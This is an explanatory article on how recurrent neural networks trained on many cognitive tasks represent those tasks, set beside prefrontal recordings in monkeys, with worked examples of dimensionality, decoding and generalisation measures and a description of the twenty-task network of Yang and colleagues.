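# Task representations in networks trained on many cognitive tasks, compared with task coding in the cortex

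## What is a task representation, in a network and in the cortex?

A task representation is the pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial neural network, that goes with performing one task rather than another. Neuroscientists look for task representations mainly in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, in monkeys and people. Since the late 2010s they have also looked for them in recurrent neural networks (RNNs), artificial networks whose units feed back on one another, so their activity changes over time. A researcher can train one such network on many laboratory tasks and then inspect every unit and connection, which nobody can do with a brain. This inspection doesn't by itself show whether the network's task representations resemble those in the cortex.

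A monkey looks at the centre of a screen, and a small white dot appears to the left. Under one rule, the monkey earns a reward by looking at the dot; under another, by looking away from it, to the right. *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance* used this task with no cue for the rule. The rule switched without warning after 15 to 25 correct trials, and the monkeys had to discover the change by trial and error, from whether they got a reward. The same image on the retina leads to different eye movements under the two rules, so some activity between the eye and the eye muscles must differ too.

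Psychologists class this ability as part of cognitive control, the mechanisms that organise thought and action in line with goals. In *Cognitive Control*, Badre (2024) treats responding differently to the same input as one of its defining features, and contrasts cognitive control with automatic behaviour, in which the stimulus alone determines the response.

### Three laboratory tasks

In this research, a cognitive task is a set of stimuli presented with fixed timing, together with a rule that determines the correct response to each stimulus. Researchers call each combination of stimulus and rule a condition.

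In the delayed-response task, the stimulus disappears before the animal may act. In the version used in *Trajectories of Response Inhibition Development in Adolescence*, a white square flashes for half a second at one of eight places on a circle. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, the central fixation point goes out, and the monkey has 0.6 seconds to look at the place where the square was. The task tests working memory because the monkey has to remember that place during the delay.

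The same monkeys also did an anti-response task, the antisaccade (a saccade is a rapid eye movement). The same square appeared at one of the same eight places, but the monkey had to look at the point diametrically opposite. Unlike the plain version, this task requires the monkey to suppress its natural glance at the square and work out a location where there is nothing to see.

The context-dependent decision task comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two monkeys watched a cloud of coloured, drifting dots and then looked at one of two targets. A cue at the fixation point told them whether to choose by the dots' prevailing motion or prevailing colour. On many trials, motion and colour favoured different targets. The experimenters also varied the strength of both signals at random, so the motion could be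 hard to judge when the colour was obvious. Over 163,187 trials, the first monkey's choices followed the relevant feature closely and the irrelevant one only weakly.

Tasks like these are interesting to study together because they overlap. In *Robust encoding of stimulus–response mapping by neurons in visual cortex*, for example, two monkeys memorised the location of a cue, then chose the target at that location in some blocks and the target at a different location in others. The two tasks require different responses, but both require remembering the cue's location. A brain or network could use the same memory mechanism for both tasks or a separate one for each.

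### The recurrent network

The networks in this field are small, usually with between 64 and a few hundred units. Each unit has an activity level that stands in for a neuron's firing rate, and the list of all these levels at one moment is a vector $\mathbf{r}$. It changes according to

$$\tau \frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\mathbf{r} + f\left(W_{\text{rec}}\mathbf{r} + W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b} + \text{noise}\right)$$

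The term $-\mathbf{r}$ makes activity decay, at a rate set by the time constant $\tau$, unless something renews it. Other units renew it through the recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$, and the inputs $\mathbf{u}$ do so through the input weights $W_{\text{in}}$; $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant background drive. The nonlinear function $f$ is applied to the total. Common choices are tanh, which levels off at -1 and +1, and softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, which never goes negative and has no upper limit. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) uses this equation with 64 units, tanh and a $\tau$ of 100 milliseconds. If a computer solves it in steps of 20 milliseconds, each unit keeps 80 per cent of its old activity at each step and takes 20 per cent from the new drive. An isolated unit's response to a stimulus would therefore fade within a few hundred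 milliseconds, so any memory that outlasts a delay of a second or more has to come from units exciting one another.

Researchers call these recurrent units hidden units because they are neither input nor output. They receive three kinds of input: a fixation signal, which is on while the network should withhold a response; the stimulus; and the rule input, which specifies the task. The rule input is usually "one-hot", meaning that it has one line per task, with the current task's line at 1 and the others at 0. For task $k$, it therefore adds the same vector of weights, column $k$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, to the units' drive at every moment of the trial.

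A constant push can reverse a response only because $f$ is curved. If $f$ were a straight line, the activity would be the sum of a part due to the stimulus and a part due to the rule. Moving the dot from left to right would then shift the output by the same amount under both rules, so the network could not look towards the dot under one rule and away from it under the other. With a curved $f$, the push can move some units to where they respond steeply to the stimulus and others to where they barely respond.

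A set of output units, the readout, takes weighted sums of the hidden activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trains 256-unit networks on 11 tasks at once. Each network has 33 outputs: one for maintaining fixation and 32 arranged in a ring, each standing for a direction. The network should answer with a bump of activity on the ring, centred on the correct direction, and a trial counts as correct if the answer falls within 36 degrees of that direction. After 50,000 rounds of training, the networks got more than 95 per cent of trials correct on all 11 tasks.

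The network is trained by gradient descent. Its weights start at arbitrary values. The computer runs a batch of trials, measures the error (typically the squared difference between actual and correct output, averaged over time), calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This repeats many thousands of times with the tasks shuffled together. The researcher specifies the correct outputs but, in the standard set-up, not how the hidden units should divide the work, so any organisation among them comes from the tasks, the design of the network and the training procedure.

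During training, the network receives the full correct output at every time step, but a monkey gets only a drop of juice or none. The rule input also makes the task easier for the network because it stays on throughout the trial, whereas the monkeys in the unannounced-switch experiment had to infer the rule and then keep it in mind.

### Recording from the cortex

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. The region of most interest for tasks is the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. *Encoding of visual stimuli and behavioral goals in distinct anatomical areas* (Basile, Gerbella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the classical view that this region guides behaviour using abstract rules and remembered information. Its upper part, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and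 the parietal cortex further back both contain neurons that respond differently to the same stimulus depending on the task (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*).

Other regions are also involved. *Quantitative meta-analysis of fMRI and PET studies reveals consistent activation* pooled 13 papers that compared looking away with looking towards in human volunteers. Looking away consistently produced stronger activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the eye-movement fields of the frontal lobe, the parietal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex on the brain's inner surface, and elsewhere.

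The two main methods measure different things. In monkeys, experimenters lower fine electrodes into the cortex and record the spikes of individual neurons, or of a few neighbouring neurons that they cannot tell apart. Mante and colleagues analysed 388 recordings of individual neurons and 1,014 of these small groups. They made most of the recordings in separate sessions and combined them afterwards into a "population". This is common practice, but it loses information about what the neurons did together on a given trial.

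Researchers usually study task representations in people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel holds many thousands of neurons. If half of them prefer one rule and half the other, their preferences can cancel out in the signal. fMRI can show whether a region is more active overall. For example, the prefrontal cortex is more active when people have just switched tasks, a standard finding that *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* replicates. To study how a region represents a task, researchers compare the pattern across many voxels between conditions.

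### State space and selectivity

Network activity and neural recordings can both be described in a state space, which has one axis for the activity of each unit or the firing rate of each neuron. The activity of the whole population at one moment is a point in this space, and over the course of a trial the point traces a trajectory. The arrangement of the points for different conditions is the representational geometry, and its dimensionality is the number of independent axes needed to account for it.

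A variable such as the rule or the remembered location is rarely encoded by its own dedicated neuron. More often, it changes the activity of many neurons together, which moves the population's activity along one direction in a space with one axis per neuron. A set of such directions defines a subspace. Mante and colleagues found theirs in two steps. They kept the 12 directions along which activity varied most, then used regression to find four axes within those, one each for choice, motion, colour and context. Single neurons in their data carried mixtures of the four signals. The signals could be separated at the population level in the first monkey, but colour and choice remained mixed in the second.

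*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron as having pure selectivity if it responds to only one variable, and mixed selectivity if it responds to several. Mixed selectivity is linear if the neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the variables' separate effects, and nonlinear otherwise.

Their worked example also applies to the dot task. Let $S$ be 1 if the dot is on the right and 0 if it is on the left, and let $C$ be 1 under the "towards" rule and 0 under "away". Suppose one neuron fires at rate $C$ and another at rate $S$, so both are purely selective. A downstream neuron should fire when the correct response is to look right, but it can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

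It cannot do the job. The sum would have to exceed the threshold for towards-right and away-left, and fall below it for the other two conditions. But each pair of conditions contains $S=1$ once and $C=1$ once, so the sums for the two pairs add up to the same total, and one pair cannot lie wholly above the threshold with the other wholly below. A third neuron with linear mixed selectivity, firing at $1-(S+C)/2$, does not help, since it adds nothing that the first two lack. A neuron that fires at $1-SC$ does, because it singles out one combination:

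| Rule | Dot | C | S | Third neuron, 1 − SC | Correct look | Readout: 3 − C − S − 2 × third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards | right | 1 | 1 | 0 | right | 1 |
| towards | left | 1 | 0 | 1 | left | 0 |
| away | right | 0 | 1 | 1 | left | 0 |
| away | left | 0 | 0 | 1 | right | 1 |

In the state space of the first two neurons and the linear one, the four conditions lie at the corners of a flat four-sided figure, and no plane can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The nonlinear neuron moves one corner out of the flat figure, which turns it into a tetrahedron, and a plane can then separate the corners into any two groups.

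Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on the variables the experimenter chose. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if the variables are "written" and "spoken", but purely selective if the variable is praise. They also point out that purely selective and linearly mixed neurons can produce the same geometry, up to a rotation. A linear readout can therefore get the same information from either kind of population.

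### Two accounts of control

One part of a task representation is the control representation, which Badre, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in *The dimensionality of neural representations for control*, define as activity that lets the same input lead to different outputs, depending on a goal, rule or context. It is distinct from both the input and the output. In the dot example, it is the brain activity that differs between "towards" and "away" and causes the eyes to move differently. Theories differ on where it is located.

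On the modulatory account, a task representation sits outside the route from stimulus to response and biases processing along it. Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen proposed the classic version in *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function* (2001). In their theory, the prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the goal and sends signals to other brain structures, biasing activity toward the pathways the task needs. The standard illustration is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Because reading is the stronger habit, the model has a unit for "name the colour" that adds support to the weaker colour-naming pathway until that pathway determines the response. Without that unit, the model would still respond, but it would read the word.

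On the transmissive account, the control representation is part of the pathway from stimulus to response. It combines stimulus, rule and response in one pattern, and later stages read the response directly from that pattern, much as the readout in the table does. This account relies on nonlinear mixed selectivity. Badre and colleagues report that mixed-selective neurons can make up 30 to 50 per cent of the task-selective neurons in areas like the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Their presence does not show that the transmissive account is correct, though, because a biasing signal could also depend on combinations of cue and stimulus.

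The RNN's design also doesn't determine before training whether the task representation will be modulatory or integrated. The rule input looks modulatory because it comes from outside the network, but it feeds into the same hidden units that carry the stimulus. Training can turn those units into separate pathways that the rule switches on and off, or into one integrated mixture. Badre's later review warns against treating the choice as all or nothing for the brain, where there is evidence both for reusable task components and for patterns unique to one combination of stimulus, rule and response.

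### Why researchers train networks at all

Until recently, experimenters mostly recorded from animals performing a single task. Such recordings can show that a neuron responds to motion or to a remembered location, but not whether the neurons that hold a location in the delayed-response task also hold it in a different task, because that requires recording the same neurons during both. Training a monkey on one demanding task can take months, so training it on twenty is not feasible.

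Xiao-Jing Wang's group at New York University trained a single network to perform twenty cognitive tasks. In the Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility*, Guangyu Robert Yang, a former graduate student in the group, called the network "very simple compared to what can be done now in machine learning". He saw value in it because the group had spent a long time understanding how it works, and because experimenters could test it on people or animals that perform several related tasks.

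Researchers have begun those experiments. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* compares the firing of the same prefrontal neurons across three tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks, one of which shared its colour judgement with the second and its pair of response directions with the third. The researchers recorded 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and several hundred in other regions. Three tasks are far fewer than twenty, but they are enough to study the same questions in the cortex as in a network.

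The first question is which parts of a network's activity are shared between tasks, and which are specific to each task, when a single set of units has learned many tasks. The second is whether the cortex organizes its tasks in the same way.

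## How is the geometry of a task representation measured?

Researchers compare the representational geometry of a trained network and a monkey's cortex, rather than individual neurons, because no unit in the network corresponds to any particular cell. They can measure this geometry in several ways, which can produce different results from the same data.

### Separability against generalisation

An extra dimension lets a linear readout separate more groupings of the conditions, as in the dot task. Badre and colleagues argue that this separability reduces generalisation. A high-dimensional code gives distinct activity patterns even to similar inputs, so a small disturbance can push the activity into the wrong pattern, and what a readout learns about one input is of little use for a new, similar one. A low-dimensional code reuses a few patterns, so learning carries over to similar inputs, but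 the readout can separate fewer groupings.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, give a simple case where fewer dimensions help. One neuron responds to sound in the left ear, another to sound in the right, and the task is to judge which sound is louder. A readout trained on only six noisy examples in this two-dimensional space will probably draw its boundary at a bad angle, because it fits the noise in those examples. If the activity is first projected onto one axis, the difference between the two neurons' responses, the same six examples are enough to place the boundary well.

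Badre and colleagues apply this trade-off to cognitive control. In task switching, people already know the rules, so they gain little from generalisation. Switching is difficult because the situations look almost identical and may differ only in the cue. A high-dimensional code should help because it moves the representations of such similar situations far apart.

Sharing hidden representations between tasks helps a network learn new tasks but makes multitasking harder. For example, a network might receive a word and an ink colour and answer by speaking or pressing a button, which makes four tasks. If each input has one hidden representation for both kinds of answer, the network can quickly learn a new task with sounds by linking the sounds to existing connections. But if it has to read a word aloud and press a button for the colour at the same time, each input also drives the other task's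 output, and the two tasks interfere. Using a separate hidden representation for each task removes the interference, but the network must then learn the sound task from scratch.

The predictions about practice are less clear. Badre and colleagues leave open whether high dimensionality matters most early on, while a task still needs cognitive control, or builds up with practice and makes the task automatic.

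When they wrote their review, they knew of no evidence that high-dimensional codes were associated with greater flexibility or less interference. One finding seemed to suggest the opposite. In human EEG recordings, strong patterns that combined rule, stimulus and response preceded larger switching costs on the next trial, particularly when that trial shared some features with the previous one. The trade-off follows from geometry, but its predicted effects on behaviour were still hypotheses.

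### Counting dimensions

The simplest measure is the rank. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per condition, each entry being a neuron's average firing rate in that condition. The dimensionality is then

$$d = \operatorname{rank}(X),$$

the smallest number of axes that can specify all the columns. Rank treats every axis alike, so an axis with a barely measurable amount of variation counts as much as one that carries nearly all of it.

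The participation ratio is a graded alternative. The researcher subtracts each neuron's mean across conditions and computes the covariance matrix of what remains. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal axes, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

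If the variance is equal along $D$ axes and zero elsewhere, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the rank is 3 but the participation ratio is only about 1.5. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) applies the same formula to the signals that one neural population sends another, where a few of the available dimensions may carry most of the predictive information.

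### What a readout could do

Neither number measures which variables a downstream neuron could extract. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) tests this with two measures, both based on linear decoders trained on the activity.

Shattering dimensionality is the mean accuracy over all balanced groupings, meaning all the ways to divide $c$ conditions into two equal halves:

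$$SD = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \text{accuracy}(g), \qquad G = \frac{1}{2}\binom{c}{c/2}.$$

Four conditions can be split into two equal groups in 3 ways, and eight conditions in 35 ways. Despite its name, shattering dimensionality is a decoding accuracy rather than a number of axes. Chance is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

Cross-condition generalisation concerns one variable at a time. The researcher trains a decoder for the variable on a set $S$ of conditions, tests it on the conditions left out, and averages over the possible choices of $S$:

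$$CCGP = \big\langle \text{accuracy}(\text{train on } S,\ \text{test on the rest}) \big\rangle_S.$$

Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, use coloured shapes to explain a test for abstract codes. A decoder learns to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes and is then tested on blue ones. This is much stricter than ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some trials from every condition, so the decoder has seen both colours during training. A variable has an abstract code if its decoder passes the stricter test.

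Bernardi and colleagues also define a parallelism score, which needs no decoder. One vector in state space runs from the red circle to the red triangle, and another runs from the blue circle to the blue triangle. With four conditions, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, using the pairing of circles with triangles that makes the cosine largest. Parallel vectors usually mean good generalisation but don't guarantee it. For example, the blue circle and triangle may lie so close together that noise hides the difference between them.

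Representational similarity analysis takes yet another approach and describes the whole geometry without choosing a variable. It begins with a table of distances between the conditions' activity patterns,

$$D_{ij} = \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert,$$

or another measure of dissimilarity, such as one minus the correlation between the patterns. The researcher computes one such table for a brain region and one for a network, then correlates their entries. This works even if one system has 200 neurons and the other 256 units, because both tables have one row and one column per condition.

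### A worked example

Suppose a population codes two variables, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1. In the dot task, $a$ could be the rule (towards or away) and $b$ the side of the dot (right or left). Three neurons fire, relative to their averages, at

$$(a,\; b,\; e \cdot ab),$$

where $e$ sets the strength of the nonlinear mixing. There are four conditions and three balanced groupings: by $a$, by $b$ and by the product $ab$. The product is the grouping that matters for behaviour, because the correct response is to look right exactly when $ab = +1$.

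The variances along the three axes are 1, 1 and $e^2$, so

$$PR = \frac{(2+e^2)^2}{2+e^4}.$$

At $e=0$ the four points form a square with a participation ratio of 2, and a linear readout can separate the conditions by $a$ or by $b$ but not by $ab$. For any $e$ above zero, a linear readout can also separate them by $ab$, because the third neuron's activity differs by $2e$ between those two groups.

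For generalisation, train a decoder for $b$ using only the conditions where $a=+1$. Those two points are $(1, 1, e)$ and $(1, -1, -e)$. The natural boundary lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, which gives the decoder the weights $(0, 1, e)$. The decoder's output for $b=+1$ is then

- $1 + e^2$ where $a=+1$, the conditions it learned from
- $1 - e^2$ where $a=-1$, the conditions it has never seen.

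The outputs for $b=-1$ are the same with the sign reversed. At $e=0.5$ the margins are 1.25 and 0.75, so the decoder still classifies the new conditions correctly. At $e=1$ the second margin is zero, and the decoder is at chance there.

Real neurons are noisy, so the scores in the table are calculated with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each neuron. The calculation assumes that the decoders have enough trials to find the boundaries described above. A grouping that no plane can separate is scored at chance.

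| e | Participation ratio | Separable groupings | Shattering dimensionality | Accuracy for b in the new conditions | Parallelism score for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 3 of 3 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |

The intermediate code supports the correct response in the dot task, which the flat code cannot, and a readout trained on $b$ under one rule still works reasonably well under the other. However, it separates the $ab$ grouping somewhat less well than the code at $e=1$ and generalises somewhat less well than the code at $e=0$. Separability and generalisation therefore trade off along this family of codes, but a researcher who finds that one is high cannot conclude that the other is low. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that both stay high across a wide range of these distorted squares.

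If $e$ exceeds 1, the second margin becomes negative and the decoder systematically misclassifies the new conditions. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a similar effect in real recordings. A decoder trained to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen scored 0.73 for the position of the prey the person had chosen to chase and 0.32 for the prey the person had not chosen. A score that far below 0.5 still shows a consistent relation between the two codes, but with the axis reversed.

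The example also shows a weakness of representational similarity analysis. Two conditions that differ in one variable are $2\sqrt{1+e^2}$ apart, and two that differ in both are $2\sqrt{2}$ apart. At both $e=0$ and $e=0.5$, four of the six distances share a smaller value and the other two share a larger one, in the same places in the table. The correlation between the two tables is therefore exactly 1, even though a linear readout can solve the task from only one of the codes. Comparing the sizes of the distances would reveal the difference, but a correlation discards that information.

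### Noise, conditions and neurons

Rank and participation ratio both rise with noise, because random fluctuations move the points in directions where the underlying code doesn't vary. In the flat code of the example, single trials with the noise above have variances of 1.25, 1.25 and 0.25, which raises the rank to 3 and the participation ratio to 2.37, close to the 2.45 of the code that uses a third dimension. Adding 97 neurons that carry only the same noise raises the ratio over many single trials to about 79. Averaging repeated trials reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

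One way to measure dimensionality despite noise is to estimate the noise from the variation between repeated trials and count only the axes whose variance exceeds it. Fusi and colleagues warn that this usually underestimates the dimensionality, because the threshold is set by the largest noise component, which may lie in a direction that doesn't affect the readout. They favour counting the groupings of conditions that a linear decoder can separate on trials it was not trained on, since a separation that depends on noise in the training trials will fail on new ones. With many conditions, the number of separable groupings $N$ grows roughly as $2^d$, where $d$ is the dimensionality, so $\log_2 N$ estimates $d$.

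Noise inflates the rank and the participation ratio, but it lowers shattering dimensionality because conditions whose clouds of trials overlap are harder to tell apart. Two laboratories studying the same code could therefore report opposite trends if one had noisier recordings and they used different measures.

The number of conditions limits the dimensionality that an experiment can measure. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, so $c$ conditions can span at most $c-1$ dimensions, however many neurons are recorded. Some papers, including that of Fusi and colleagues, add one dimension for the distance of the points from the origin, which makes the maximum $c$. By that count, two variables with $k$ values each could produce up to $k^2$ dimensions, but purely selective neurons could produce only $2k-1$. With four values each, these limits are 16 and 7.

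The number of conditions isn't always obvious. Fusi and colleagues discuss a reaching task with 27 target directions. If the neurons respond in nearly the same way to each group of three neighbouring directions, the effective maximum dimensionality is about 9. A dimensionality of 8 would then be close to the maximum, even though it is far below 27.

The size of the sample matters as well. Chun and colleagues show that, when all the numbers involved are large and the responses are fairly uniform, the participation ratio calculated from $P$ conditions and $Q$ neurons follows

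$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{observed}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}.$$

With 200 stimuli, 100 neurons and a true value of 50, the observed value would be about 29. Noise biases the estimate upward, so the two biases can partly cancel and produce a plausible value that is close to the true one only by coincidence.

Researchers can read out every unit of a network but only a sample of the neurons in a cortical area, so the cortical code may look lower-dimensional just because of the sampling. Chun and colleagues correct for this with an estimator that leaves out the terms that cause the bias. If each condition was recorded at least twice, the estimator can also remove independent noise by multiplying responses from different repeats. On recordings from mouse and macaque visual areas and on human fMRI, all made with natural images, its estimates changed the least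 of those compared when neurons or stimuli were removed.

Correcting for a limited number of stimuli may be inappropriate for a laboratory task with eight conditions, though, because those conditions are often the whole task rather than a sample from a larger set. In that case, the only correction needed is for the sampling of neurons. Patterns across fMRI voxels present further difficulties.

### Embedding and intrinsic dimension

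All the measures so far concern the straight axes that the activity spans. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) calls the number of these axes the embedding dimension. It distinguishes this from the ambient dimension, which is the number of recorded neurons, and the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of continuous variables needed to specify where the activity is within the structure it forms.

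A ring shows the difference between intrinsic and embedding dimension. One angle gives the position of any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Its embedding dimension is 2 if it lies flat and 3 or more if it bends out of the plane, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 in both cases. Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings from neurons in the mouse thalamus that track head direction. The activity formed a ring, and the position on it matched the animal's heading, but the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimension was much higher than 1.

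They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the population carries, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit arranges them for later processing. Bending the ring adds no information about the heading, but it changes what a linear readout can do with that information. A decoder trained to separate top from bottom on the left half of a flat ring will also work on the right half, but on a bent ring it may fail, as the decoder for $b$ did when $e$ grew.

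In most of the tasks in this field, the conditions are a few combinations of discrete variables, and researchers report the embedding dimension. Fascianelli and colleagues state explicitly that this is the dimension they report, but in many papers the reader has to infer it. Intrinsic dimension matters more when a task includes a continuous variable, such as the remembered direction in the delayed-response task.

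### Is dimensionality a red herring?

The neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, thinks his field reads too much into estimates of dimensionality. Older studies found low-dimensional activity almost everywhere, while newer ones, with many more neurons, found high-dimensional activity. Perich doubts that these findings really conflict, because low dimensionality was probably to be expected from simple laboratory tasks, and the same activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and low-dimensional by another.

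Perich compares neural activity to an article printed on a sheet of paper and folded into an origami crane. The sheet is still two-dimensional, and you would have to unfold it to read the text. But the crane occupies three dimensions, and you need all three to say that its wings are on opposite sides of its body. He gives the example of grid cells in the rat, which fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves about. Their activity spans about six linear dimensions, forms the three-dimensional shape of a doughnut, and varies along a two-dimensional surface. Perich considers all three numbers valid answers to how many dimensions the activity has. He worries that arguments over whether activity is "high" or "low" dimensional will distract from what the neurons compute.

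A small change to the worked example supports him. If the three neurons instead have the activity $(a,\; 0.5\,b,\; ab)$, $b$ becomes the weak signal and the product becomes strong. The variances are still 1, 1 and 0.25 in some order, and the participation ratio (2.45), the rank (3) and the shattering dimensionality are unchanged. But a decoder for $b$ trained where $a=+1$ now has a margin of −0.75 where $a=-1$, so it gets the new conditions wrong. The two codes have the same shape and differ only in which variable lies along which axis, so no measure that ignores the condition labels can distinguish them.

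That objection has much less force against cross-condition generalisation, which tests whether a readout for a specific variable carries over to other conditions. It applies partly to shattering dimensionality, which is a single number but is calculated from accuracies that show which groupings of conditions can be read out. Papers that report all 35 accuracies give much more information than a count of axes.

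Changes in dimensionality are also easier to interpret than absolute values, as long as the task, the neurons and the number of trials stay the same. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation raised the effective dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement, while generalisation across conditions fell. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* tracks both measures as monkeys learn. In both studies, the generalisation measure helps to show what a change in dimensionality means. Perich would probably not object to this approach, since he asks for precise definitions and several complementary views and doesn't argue against measuring dimensionality.

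Even the better measures assume that the brain reads its own activity roughly as a linear decoder does. Jazayeri and Ostojic find this plausible near the senses and the muscles. For the areas in between, which include the prefrontal cortex, they see no prior reason to assume it and note that direct evidence is lacking. A high decoding score in these areas shows that a linear decoder can extract the information, but not whether any downstream neuron uses it.

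## What forms inside a network trained on twenty tasks?

A network trained on many tasks could use a separate set of units for each task, every unit for every task, or something in between. Wang's group did the founding study of this question with its twenty-task network. In *Clustering and compositionality of task representations in a neural network*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2017) found that the network's units fell into groups, each serving several related tasks. The final version, which the Simons Foundation article describes, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in January 2019 and added many more networks and tests. Later studies of multitask networks have used its tasks, its measures or both.

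### One network, twenty tasks

The network has 256 softplus units and 85 input lines: one for fixation, 64 for stimuli and 20 for the rule, one per task. The stimulus lines form two rings of 32. Each ring stands for one modality, such as motion or colour, and each line on it has a preferred direction. A stimulus of strength $\gamma$ in direction $\psi$ drives the line with preferred direction $\theta_i$ by

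$$u_i = 0.8\,\gamma\,\exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{8\,|\psi-\theta_i|}{\pi}\right)^2\right].$$

The result is a bump of activity on the ring. A line 22.5 degrees away from the stimulus gets about 61 per cent of the peak input, and one on the far side gets almost none.

The twenty tasks form five families:

| Family | Tasks | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Go, reaction-time Go, delayed Go | Look towards the stimulus: when the fixation signal ends, as soon as the stimulus appears, or after a delay without it |
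| Anti | the same three versions | Look in the opposite direction |
| Decision | decision 1 and 2, context decision 1 and 2, multisensory decision | Look towards the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
| Delayed decision | the same five versions | The same, but the stimuli appear one after the other, with a delay between them |
| Matching | match and non-match to sample, match and non-match to category | Look towards the second stimulus if it matches the first (or, in the non-match versions, if it doesn't); otherwise keep fixating |

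In decision 1, only the first ring carries stimuli. In context decision 1, both rings do, and the network has to ignore the second. This is a version of the task that Mante and colleagues gave their monkeys. In the hardest trials, the two stimuli can be nearly equal in strength, such as 1.01 and 0.99. Most of the twenty tasks come from animal experiments, although Yang and colleagues knew of no animal studies of the context-dependent or multisensory versions of the delayed decision.

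Training mixed the tasks at random, but the two context decision tasks came up five times as often as the others. Otherwise the network got stuck ignoring the context and adding the two modalities together. That strategy gives the right answer on about 75 per cent of trials, because both modalities favour the same target on half of the trials, and when they conflict, the relevant modality still outweighs the irrelevant one half the time.

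With the adjustment, the network learned all twenty tasks. Some of its behaviour resembled that of animals. It decided more accurately when the stimuli lasted longer or differed more, and it did better with two modalities than with one. It could also remember a direction for up to five seconds, 50 times the time constant of a single unit.

Other researchers have used these tasks for different purposes. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* trains a separate network on each of the five decision tasks and follows its recurrent weights through training. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses the Go, Anti and decision families to test networks built on Dale's principle, under which a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range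 of intrinsic dimensions* uses the original 256-unit design to study the dimension of neural activity. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) uses six closely related tasks (delay, memory and decision versions of looking towards and away) to study the reuse of components when tasks arrive one after another.

*Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* extends this approach to 50 tasks with the same kind of two-ring input. Yang, Ganichev and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory*, built 44 tasks from eight basic operations, using images instead of rings and written instructions instead of rule lines. Sikarwar and Zhang (2023), in *Decoding the Enigma*, trained recurrent networks and transformers on ten working-memory tasks and again found groups of units specialised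 for particular functions.

### Grouping units by task variance

To find out which units take part in which tasks, the group needed a measure that works for any task. Task variance is the amount by which a unit's activity depends on the stimulus during one task. The researcher switches off the noise inside the trained network and runs it on many stimulus conditions. At each moment, the variance of the unit's activity across the conditions gives one number, and the average of these numbers over the trial is the task variance:

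$$TV_i(A) = \Big\langle \big(r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'}\big)^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t}$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$ in condition $j$ of task $A$. The average leaves out the initial fixation period, when there is no stimulus yet.

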